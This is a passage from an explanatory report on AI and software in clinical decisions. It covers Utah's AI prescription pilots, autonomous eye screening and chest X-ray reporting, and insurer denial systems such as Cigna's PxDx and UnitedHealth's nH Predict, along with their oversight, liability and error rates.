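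Officials also argued that critics were comparing the AI with a careful doctor whom many patients never see. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of refill requests without reviewing each one closely. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the amount last supplied, without getting a prescriber's approval or seeing the patient's medical record.

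The best argument for the pilot comes from comparing it with what would happen otherwise. Replacing a doctor who approves refills after a glance at a queue may lose very little, and even an imperfect system could do more good than harm if patients would otherwise go without their blood-pressure tablets.

The deaths figure is weaker support for the argument than it seems. Easier renewals do not help people who stop taking medicine because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who cannot afford the drug. Nobody yet knows how many Doctronic users would otherwise have missed doses. Some may have had a doctor and preferred the app.

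The state also has little evidence about how often ordinary renewals go wrong, and according to the memorandum, national data on how closely doctors review them are limited. Doctronic's benchmarks cover agreement, escalation, satisfaction and speed, but none compares its patients' health with that of similar people who renewed in the usual way. A trial could make this comparison by offering the service to a random half of eligible patients and following both halves for a year.

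### The missing health record

Surescripts can show that the woman collected lisinopril in March, but not her last blood-pressure reading, a test that found her kidneys were failing, or a hospital's decision to take her off the drug. Those facts are in her doctor's electronic record, which Doctronic does not routinely access. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone asking for lisinopril.

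A doctor who reviews the AI's work in phase one lacks the same information. The doctor can ask for more, and sometimes does, so the review is more than a formality. But a doctor who doesn't know that a hospital stopped the drug has no particular reason to ask.

The office considered three options: requiring Doctronic to either obtain the patient's record or arrange a free video appointment, encouraging patients to accept one of these, and leaving the pilot unchanged. It recommended encouragement, with Doctronic recording the reason whenever a patient declined. Officials argued that a requirement would reduce access for people who have no regular doctor. That concern seems overstated, because someone without a record could still have had the free appointment. The requirement would have excluded only people who could not or would not use either option.

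The officials' own memorandum undercuts their argument that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record matters most. It gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a medicine for which recent kidney tests are useful. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it recommends questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory results on file and a visit to a doctor at about 90 days. It also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and a visit after 60 days for patients on long-term prednisone.

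These proposals would use doctors more selectively than the three phases do. A patient on apixaban would see a doctor at set intervals however well the AI had performed, while someone on an allergy tablet might never need to. The doctor would also examine the patient and review new test results, which is likely to catch more than a second reading of the AI's notes.

### Liability for a wrong renewal

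Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But when the state reviewed the company's terms of service for the May memorandum, they included a claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a statement that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 unless a patient bought more than 50 renewals in six months.

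The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for harm from renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of judgment that exposes a doctor to a malpractice claim. By October, the FAQ said that companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or set aside their own funds.

That does not settle who would pay after a particular error. A patient might sue Doctronic, the doctor named on the prescription or both, and each could blame the other. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar who sits on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI, called the contract murky on this point in *JAMA Health Forum*. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval and the changes get less scrutiny than the original. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable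 drugs for diabetes and weight loss.

### First prescriptions for acne, and the other pilots

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its AI diagnoses the condition and starts the treatment.

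A patient scans their face with Nolla's app and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It may choose only from eight topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Under rules the state calls hard stops, the AI must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

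Nolla's pilot is safer than Doctronic's when judged by the size of the possible harm, although its AI has the harder decision. Nolla's AI has to make the diagnosis itself before starting a treatment, but a mistake would most likely cause redness or peeling. A mistake by Doctronic's AI when renewing apixaban can cause a fatal bleed, even though a doctor has already chosen the drug.

The tests for reducing review differ as well.

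| Pilot | Reviewed before the pharmacy receives them | Required result | Then reviewed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (refills) | 250 patients originally, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | No figure in the signed agreement | 1,000 patients |
| Legion Health (refills) | 250 requests | More than 98% agreement | 1,000 requests |
| Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) | 100 patients | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | 400 patients |

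Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, which would fail both of the other companies' tests. Including second opinions brings the figure to 97%, which would still fail Legion's. The companies may define agreement differently, since a Doctronic reviewer who only wanted a laboratory result counted as not agreeing. Still, Doctronic's signed agreement sets no pass mark, so the state is left to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

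Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops is a sensible addition, because the overall agreement rate can be high even if the AI makes a few dangerous errors among many easy cases. The strength of this requirement depends on how many patients should have triggered a stop. If only ten of the first 100 should have, catching all ten would still be compatible with missing 26% of such patients in the long run. The office could learn more by testing the software on several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a stop.

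According to the FAQ, two independent doctors must approve each of Nolla's early prescriptions, while HealthDay mentions only one. After the first 500 patients, a doctor will check at least 10% each month. A serious injury or system failure would bring back full review by a doctor, though the injury trigger is useful only if someone connects the injury to the prescription.

Legion's AI must refer a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. August AI, another of the October pilots, will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that August AI's system checks identity and dispensing records much as Doctronic's does, and also screens for suicidal thoughts. At first, licensed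 prescribers will review each refill before the patient gets it.

### Federal law and the FDA

Utah can waive only its own rules. Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". States decide whom to license, which is why nurse practitioners can prescribe in many of them. Utah has promised not to enforce certain state rules against Doctronic's AI, but it has not licensed the AI.

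The state says that a licensed doctor authorizes every prescription, either by approving it directly or by setting the protocol that the AI follows. This is clearly true in phase one, because a doctor approves each renewal. In the later phases, it would depend on whether a standing protocol, applied by software to a patient the doctor has never heard of, counts as that doctor's prescription. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions.

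Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that states regulate the practice of medicine, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosis or treatment. Doctronic's AI seems to fit both categories. In January the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and told Politico that the issue fell outside its remit. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

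Doctronic can therefore operate, but its legal position is not secure. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later decide that the technology needs FDA authorisation. The agreement would not protect Doctronic in that case, because the company remains subject to all federal law. The FDA has also not reviewed evidence on Doctronic's accuracy, although it has done so for some software that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor.

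A bill in Congress would clarify who may prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, would let an AI count as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Utah's permission would no longer be enough for a company like Doctronic, which would also need the FDA's before its AI could prescribe in its own name.

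## Eye screening and X-ray reading without a doctor

Utah's pilots run on temporary waivers, but some diagnostic software has permanent permission to give results that no doctor has checked. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. The software's maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls it LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

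### Diabetic eye disease in primary care

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, but regular screening prevents most of the vision loss. Medical societies recommend an eye exam every year, but many patients skip it, partly because it usually requires a separate appointment with a specialist.

LumineticsCore moves the exam to the primary care office. A trained staff member photographs both eyes, and the software decides whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy. The patient hears the result during the visit. Patients with a positive result need to see an eye specialist, and the others can wait for their next annual exam.

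Leaving out the specialist lets an ordinary clinic give patients a result in the same visit. If a specialist had to read each photograph first, most patients would go home before the result arrived. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* reports that some clinics already send photographs to specialists elsewhere, with "varying success" at getting more patients examined.

### The 2018 trial

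Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial behind the authorisation in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin set the reference diagnoses by grading wider photographs of the same eyes, taken to show depth, and scans of the retina's layers.

Unlike Doctronic's reviewing doctors, the reading centre had more evidence than the AI, so it could find damage that did not show in the AI's photographs.

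| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the AI caught) | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | Above 85% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the AI cleared) | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | Above 82.5% |

The researchers set the thresholds before they saw the results, so they could not choose them to suit the system. The AI's specificity was well above its threshold. Its sensitivity was only just high enough, and because just 198 participants had the disease, the true figure could be slightly below the 85% threshold. The AI also needs usable photographs, which the staff obtained for 96.1% of patients.

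### What the accuracy means for 1,000 patients

In the trial, 23.8% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. The table applies the AI's accuracy to 1,000 patients with usable photographs, first at that rate and then at 5%.

| | 23.8% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 238 | 50 |
| Caught | 208 | 44 |
| **Missed** | **30** | **6** |
| Patients without the disease | 762 | 950 |
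| Correctly cleared | 691 | 862 |
| **Needlessly referred** | **71** | **88** |

In the first clinic, three in four referred patients have the disease, but in the second only one in three does, even though the software is equally accurate in both. A clinic with mostly healthy patients should therefore expect most of its referrals to be false alarms.

A patient referred needlessly loses a morning and may worry, but the eye specialist will discover the mistake. A patient whose disease the AI missed goes home reassured, and nobody looks at the eye again until the next exam. If that patient skips a year, as many do, the disease has two years to progress.

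Several other autonomous eye-screening systems now exist. One of them, EyeArt, caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in a test on 30,405 screening episodes in England, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper that reviews these systems. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the company that makes AEYE-DS, report three studies of that system in more than 1,200 patients. Digital Diagnostics has developed a version of its system for a cheaper, handheld camera that needs only one photograph of each eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* covers the 2023 trial of this version at eight primary care sites.

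### Exams that patients complete

Accuracy figures leave out patients who never have an exam. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam or usual care. The AI exam took place during a clinic visit and gave a result in about ten minutes. In usual care, the clinic told patients to see an eye doctor.

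According to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*, everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the usual-care group. The 100% rate is unsurprising because staff offered the exam while patients were already in the building, a convenience the AI makes possible.

The gap is large enough to outweigh the AI's mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 young patients have the disease. (The workshop report gives about 5% for any retinopathy in young people with type 1 diabetes, so fewer would have more than mild disease.) An eye doctor who never misses a case but sees only 22% of the patients will find 11 of the 50. The AI, which examines everyone and catches 87.2% of cases, will find 44. Under these assumptions, the AI would find more cases than the doctor at any sensitivity above 22%.

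The comparison assumes that patients who keep their appointments are no more likely to be ill than those who don't. It also uses the AI's accuracy from a trial in adults, the group the FDA authorised it for. The 44 patients still have to see an eye doctor, which the 11 have already done.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial in Rwanda that measured how many patients went to a referral appointment after eye screening. An AI screened 827 patients with diabetes and found 275 who needed a referral. The researchers randomly assigned these patients to hear the AI's result immediately or to wait until a person had graded their photographs. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% went to the appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

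Both groups had the same AI screening, so the trial nearly isolates the effect of waiting for a human reader. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the true difference could be much smaller. If the young patients attended at the Rwandan rate, about 22 of the 44 would reach a specialist, still twice the 11 in usual care.

Less rigorous studies from the United States suggest the same. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reviews one in which 35.5% of patients screened with AI had a follow-up within three months, compared with 12% of the others. However, the AI in that study assisted human graders, and the researchers did not assign patients at random. None of these figures measures how many people kept their sight.

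### ChestLink and approve-only automation

LumineticsCore reports both normal and abnormal results without a doctor, while ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, can report only normal ones. This makes ChestLink an example of approve-only automation, with a "normal" report as the approval. It received its European certification in March 2022. It may report a chest X-ray without a radiologist only when it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal, and all other X-rays go to a radiologist.

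A man with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray that shows a faint shadow. If ChestLink flags the image as doubtful, a radiologist reads it, as would have happened without the software. If ChestLink wrongly reports the image as normal, no radiologist sees it. His doctor then has no reason to ask for a radiologist's reading and may stop looking for a cause in the lungs.

When ChestLink refers a healthy patient's X-ray for review, a radiologist spends a few minutes reading it. But if the software reports an abnormal X-ray as normal, the error is hard to detect, and the patient may learn of it months later, from worse symptoms or another scan. Oxipit can reduce these misses by raising the software's confidence threshold for reporting an X-ray as normal, but radiologists then have more X-rays to read.

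The MASAI breast-screening trial stopped short of this, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

### How much work it saves

The saving depends on how many X-rays are normal and on how many of those the software is confident enough to clear:

share of reading saved ≈ share of X-rays that are normal × share of normal X-rays cleared

Two studies of past X-rays report both numbers. Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* summarises one from Finnish primary care. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* covers the other, which used X-rays from emergency departments and outpatient clinics at hospitals in the Copenhagen region.

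| | Finland | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 9,579 | 1,529 |
| Normal, according to expert readers | 4,644 (48%) | 429 (28%) |
| Normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared | 36.4% | 28% |
| Share of all X-rays | about 18% | 7.8% |

The hospitals in Copenhagen would have saved less than half as much reading as the Finnish clinics, mainly because the hospitals' patients were sicker. The time saved is probably smaller still, since clearly normal X-rays are among the quickest to read.

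Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. The top of that range looks unrealistic for most hospitals. In a British study of 82,761 X-ray reports, covered in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, clinicians called about 45% of the X-rays normal. To automate 40% of the reporting there, ChestLink would have to clear nearly nine in ten normal X-rays, a far higher share than it cleared in Finland or Copenhagen.

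### The X-rays it should not have cleared

In the Finnish study, ChestLink correctly held back 99.8% of the 4,935 abnormal X-rays, but it would have cleared about ten. It would also have cleared about 1,690 normal ones, so roughly one in 170 of its automatic reports would have been wrong.

The radiologists also made errors. They originally reported 4,451 X-rays as normal, but a panel that reread the images raised the number to 4,644. At least 193 patients with normal X-rays had therefore received a report of something abnormal, and some may have had further tests because of it. ChestLink could spare some patients this by clearing their X-rays first. Whether that benefit justifies missing ten abnormalities depends on what they were, because overlooking an early tumour can harm a patient, while overlooking an old, healed rib fracture does not. Oxipit says that ChestLink missed no critical findings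 in this study.

The company made a bolder claim when it announced the certification. According to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, ChestLink had by then processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites, with 99% sensitivity and "no clinically relevant errors". If half of those X-rays were abnormal, as in Finland, 99% sensitivity means the software judged about 2,500 abnormal ones to be normal. The claim can be true only if none of the 2,500 mattered to the patient's care. That is possible, but a hospital would want to know who looked for the errors, because radiologists rereading the cleared X-rays would have found far more of them than staff who only handled complaints.

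A hospital that installs ChestLink has the same problem. Its radiologists will notice every false alarm, because they review those X-rays, but they will not see the abnormalities the software misses. The hospital's daily records will therefore make the software look overcautious even if it is also missing disease. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* identifies the same weakness in autonomous eye screening, where removing the clinician also removes the clinician's continual feedback.

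Radiologists can check for mistakes by rereading a random sample of the cleared X-rays. If one in 170 is wrong, they would need to reread about 500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. A department that clears 20 X-rays a day would take 25 days to produce that many, and rereading them all would cancel the saving in radiologists' time. Most departments would have to settle for a smaller sample and accept that a rise in errors could go unnoticed for months.

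Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends introducing the company's ChestLink software in three stages. First, the company runs ChestLink on the hospital's old X-rays to estimate how much of the work it could take over. Next, the software drafts reports while hospital and company staff monitor them. In the last stage, it reports by itself. The first stage is an advantage over Utah's approach because a hospital can test the software on thousands of its own past cases before any patient depends on it.

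ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, now belongs to Sectra, a larger company that sells imaging systems to hospitals. Sectra's *Oxipit* says that Sectra completed the purchase in April 2026.

### Liability for a result no doctor saw

When software reads an image alone and misses a tumour, there is no radiologist to sue, so the obvious parties to hold liable are the clinic that used the software and the company that made it. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for IDx-DR's results in its contracts with clinics, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". Doctronic tried to disclaim all malpractice liability in its terms of service.

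The AMA holds that developers of autonomous systems are in the best position to manage liability for misdiagnoses and should accept it. Doctors have an interest in not being sued, but there is also a good argument for the policy. A family doctor cannot check the software's reading of a retina, and a developer that pays for mistakes has a reason to look for them.

The promise is an agreement between the company and the clinic, so a patient can still sue the clinic. It is worth only as much as the company's insurance and assets. It would probably not protect a doctor who ignored a patient's complaint of blurred vision because the software had found nothing. It also does not guarantee compensation for every missed case. A system with 87.2% sensitivity misses about one diseased patient in eight when it is working as authorised, and a court may not regard such a miss as negligence or a product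 defect.

Doctors who work alongside an AI face a different legal risk. In mock-jury experiments, participants were more willing to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. The participants only read written cases, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. Still, a radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to agree with the AI even when her own reading is better. If she wrongly dismisses a flagged shadow, the record will show that the software found it, and she is much more likely to end up in court than if she orders an unnecessary scan because of a flag.

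This pressure could make human review less useful. A reviewer who accepts flags to avoid being sued will correct few false alarms, however skilled she is. ChestLink avoids this problem for the X-rays it clears because no radiologist reviews them, but someone else must then be responsible for the result.

### How Medicare pays for clinical software

Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has struggled to fit software into payment rules written for doctors' work and hospital equipment. It sorts hospital outpatient services into payment groups. If Medicare doesn't pay separately for a service, the hospital must cover its cost from the payment for the main procedure. The hospital then has little financial reason to buy software that adds to its costs, even if the software helps patients.

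In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed an interim payment policy for "Software as a Medical Service". Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* explains that the term covers software whose analyses support clinical decisions. CMS would put 36 billing codes in this category. It would move 21 of them, which were already paid for separately, from ordinary clinical groups into groups for new technology and keep their rates close to those of 2026.

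Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog, calls the plan a "holding pen" because CMS has not decided how to value such software in the long run. Valuing it is hard because the software can cost a great deal to develop and test but almost nothing to run on one more patient. CMS also proposed moving algorithm-only laboratory services to its physician fee schedule, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*.

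National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* reports that CMS released the final hospital rule on 4 November and that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. At least one software service moved to a new technology group. Vektor Medical announced that hospitals will receive separate payment for vMap, which uses a standard heart tracing to locate the source of an irregular heartbeat. Medicare could previously include that payment in the fee for the procedure that treats the heartbeat. One company's announcement is not enough to establish that CMS adopted the whole proposal.

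vMap gives information to a doctor who is planning a procedure, so it is decision support. The new category therefore does not reserve separate payment for software that works alone, and by itself it gives hospitals no particular reason to remove the doctor. It also has little effect on an independent family practice that uses LumineticsCore, because Medicare pays such practices under the doctors' schedule.

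On 13 November, CMS suggested going further in a roadmap for "clinical super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in medicine. According to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*, the document is not binding but raises the possibility of AI providing parts of Medicare's annual wellness visits. It also proposes judging such systems by whether they are "better than today". An AI eye exam easily meets that standard if the patient would otherwise have had none. The standard would be harder for ChestLink to meet, because a radiologist would have read the X-ray anyway.

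## Insurance denials that doctors sign in bulk

When ChestLink clears an X-ray, no doctor signs the reading. American health insurers often can't leave the doctor out, because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. But an insurer can still organise the work so that the doctor signs the refusal without reviewing the claim.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in autumn 2021 because his bones hurt. It confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill and called the test "not medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, used internal records to report that she had denied roughly 60,000 claims in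 one month.

### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill carries a code for the test and a code for the patient's condition, and Cigna keeps a list of the conditions that justify each test. If the patient's condition is on the list for that test, the computer pays the claim; otherwise, the claim goes into a batch of proposed denials for a medical director.

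Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed batches of denials electronically without opening any patient's file. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to the company's records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Doctors spent about 100 hours on all of those denials. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 75 doctors full time for the two months.

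If the former employees are right, the computer in effect decided refusals as well as approvals, although this was officially approve-only automation. The doctors had the legal power to decide but had neither the patient's records nor the time to read them, which makes this nominal review. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

### Why a real review would not have paid

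An ordinary denial goes through data entry, a nurse and a medical director, and former executives said it can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills than to deny them.

Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that this would save $2.4 million a year by refusing 17,800 claims that it had been paying. The saving is about $135 per refused claim, which is less than an ordinary denial could cost, so it depended on doctors not reviewing the claims.

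Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team that built PxDx, defended the design to ProPublica. He said that reviewing every refusal by hand would require many more medical directors, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. His point about cost is fair, and a denial signed in 1.2 seconds can still be correct, because the patient's file may add nothing if the list is sound and the diagnosis code is accurate.

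Van Terheyden's case shows that a doctor signing denials from a list can miss a justified claim, and that a closer review may not catch the mistake. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients were likely to go that far. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

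### Cigna's reply

In a public statement on 27 July, Cigna (2023) blamed "recent media misrepresentations" for confusion about the process. Cigna also says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The computer automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code or appeal. A doctor in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the refused amount.

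The timing limits the harm, because a patient who has already had the test can lose money but still has the result. The 94% figure is less reassuring, because even a small percentage of refusals affected many people. If that rate held in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals came from about five million claims in two months.

Cigna also says that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. That is hard to reconcile with 1.2 seconds per claim, unless "review" means confirming that the computer found a mismatch. The company called ProPublica's description of the process incorrect but did not answer its detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna also says that PxDx is simple sorting technology and involves no AI. That appears to be true, but it doesn't change how much reviewing a doctor does when signing 50 refusals unread.

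Cigna members have sued the insurer in a federal court in California. On 30 October 2026, they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

The dispute over nH Predict concerns a different insurer and patients who were still receiving care. Many older Americans have a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides their Medicare benefits. After a hospital stay, they may need weeks in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long it will pay. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, built nH Predict to forecast the length of these nursing facility stays. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate a discharge date.

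Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), he spent about a month without physical activity while the bones healed, then began physical therapy. His UnitedHealth plan paid for his care from 1 July to 20 July, then stopped on the grounds that more days in the facility were not medically necessary. His physical therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. The family appealed and lost, then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

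In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict override the patients' doctors. They say the company set a target of keeping nursing stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a reviewer could not have granted one extra day and still met the target. If it applied to the average across many patients, the reviewer would have had to offset the extra day by shortening someone else's stay.

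A reviewer in that position might have the full medical record and an hour to read it but lack the authority to act on it. The review would also be nominal, though for a different reason than at Cigna.

UnitedHealth denies all of this. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing by the two sides, the company says that physician medical directors, not AI, made the coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company does not use nH Predict for coverage determinations. Even if a doctor signed every denial, the forecast may still have largely determined which stays were considered for denial, and when.

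### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims. The other two are based on the insurer's contract with its members, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court may have to decide whether a physician who signs what a tool recommends has made the decision.

On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports. The documents include information on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

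UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the central allegations and argues that the case is unsuitable for a class action. In late October the case was still awaiting a ruling on that point. No court has yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

### What a 90% reversal rate measures

The figure of 1.2 seconds per denial comes from Cigna's records of PxDx, but some accounts combine it with a figure from the lawsuit over nH Predict to describe a single AI with a 90% error rate. In that lawsuit, the plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth responds that this figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

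Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only appealed denials. The plaintiffs also say that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a number they take from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. If both figures held, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong.

Better data come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for nursing facility admission at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

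| What happened to the refusal | Per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 171 |
| Appealed and upheld | 9 |
| Never appealed | 820 |

If every reversal corrected a mistake, between 17% and 99% of the refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow that range. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than 95%, but some are too ill to try. A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was careless, because an appeal can bring in records that the first reviewer never had.

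Reversal rates also depend on how an insurer handles appeals. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation overall, but the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The insurer with the 14% rate may make better initial decisions, or it may be less willing to reverse wrong ones.

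NaviHealth's record is still worrying. It handled half of nursing-facility requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. When its refusals were appealed, the insurers reversed 97% of them. At UnitedHealth the reversal rate was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Such high rates give insurers reason to doubt the refusals that were not appealed. But these figures concern admissions, while Lokken's dispute was about ending a stay, and they do not show what part nH Predict played.

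To find the real error rate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all the refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. It reviewed fewer than 400,000 approval requests in 2023, while Medicare Advantage insurers reviewed nearly 50 million, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of these reviews in six states under a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

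Software can help approve a request, but under the programme's rules only a licensed clinician can refuse one. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it with more evidence.

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives each company a financial reason to refuse requests, and the clinicians who sign the refusals work on its behalf. CMS cannot tell from savings alone whether WISeR works, because refusing a necessary operation saves as much as refusing a useless one. It would also need to know how many refusals were wrong and how long the clinicians spent on them.

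### What state laws require of the clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision. The law applies to algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid the law by describing its system as simple sorting.

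California's law requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Someone who signs a batch of denials without opening a file would seem to break this rule. The law sets no minimum time for a review, although California does set maximum times for insurers to reach a decision. A similar Arizona law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment, but it also sets no minimum time.

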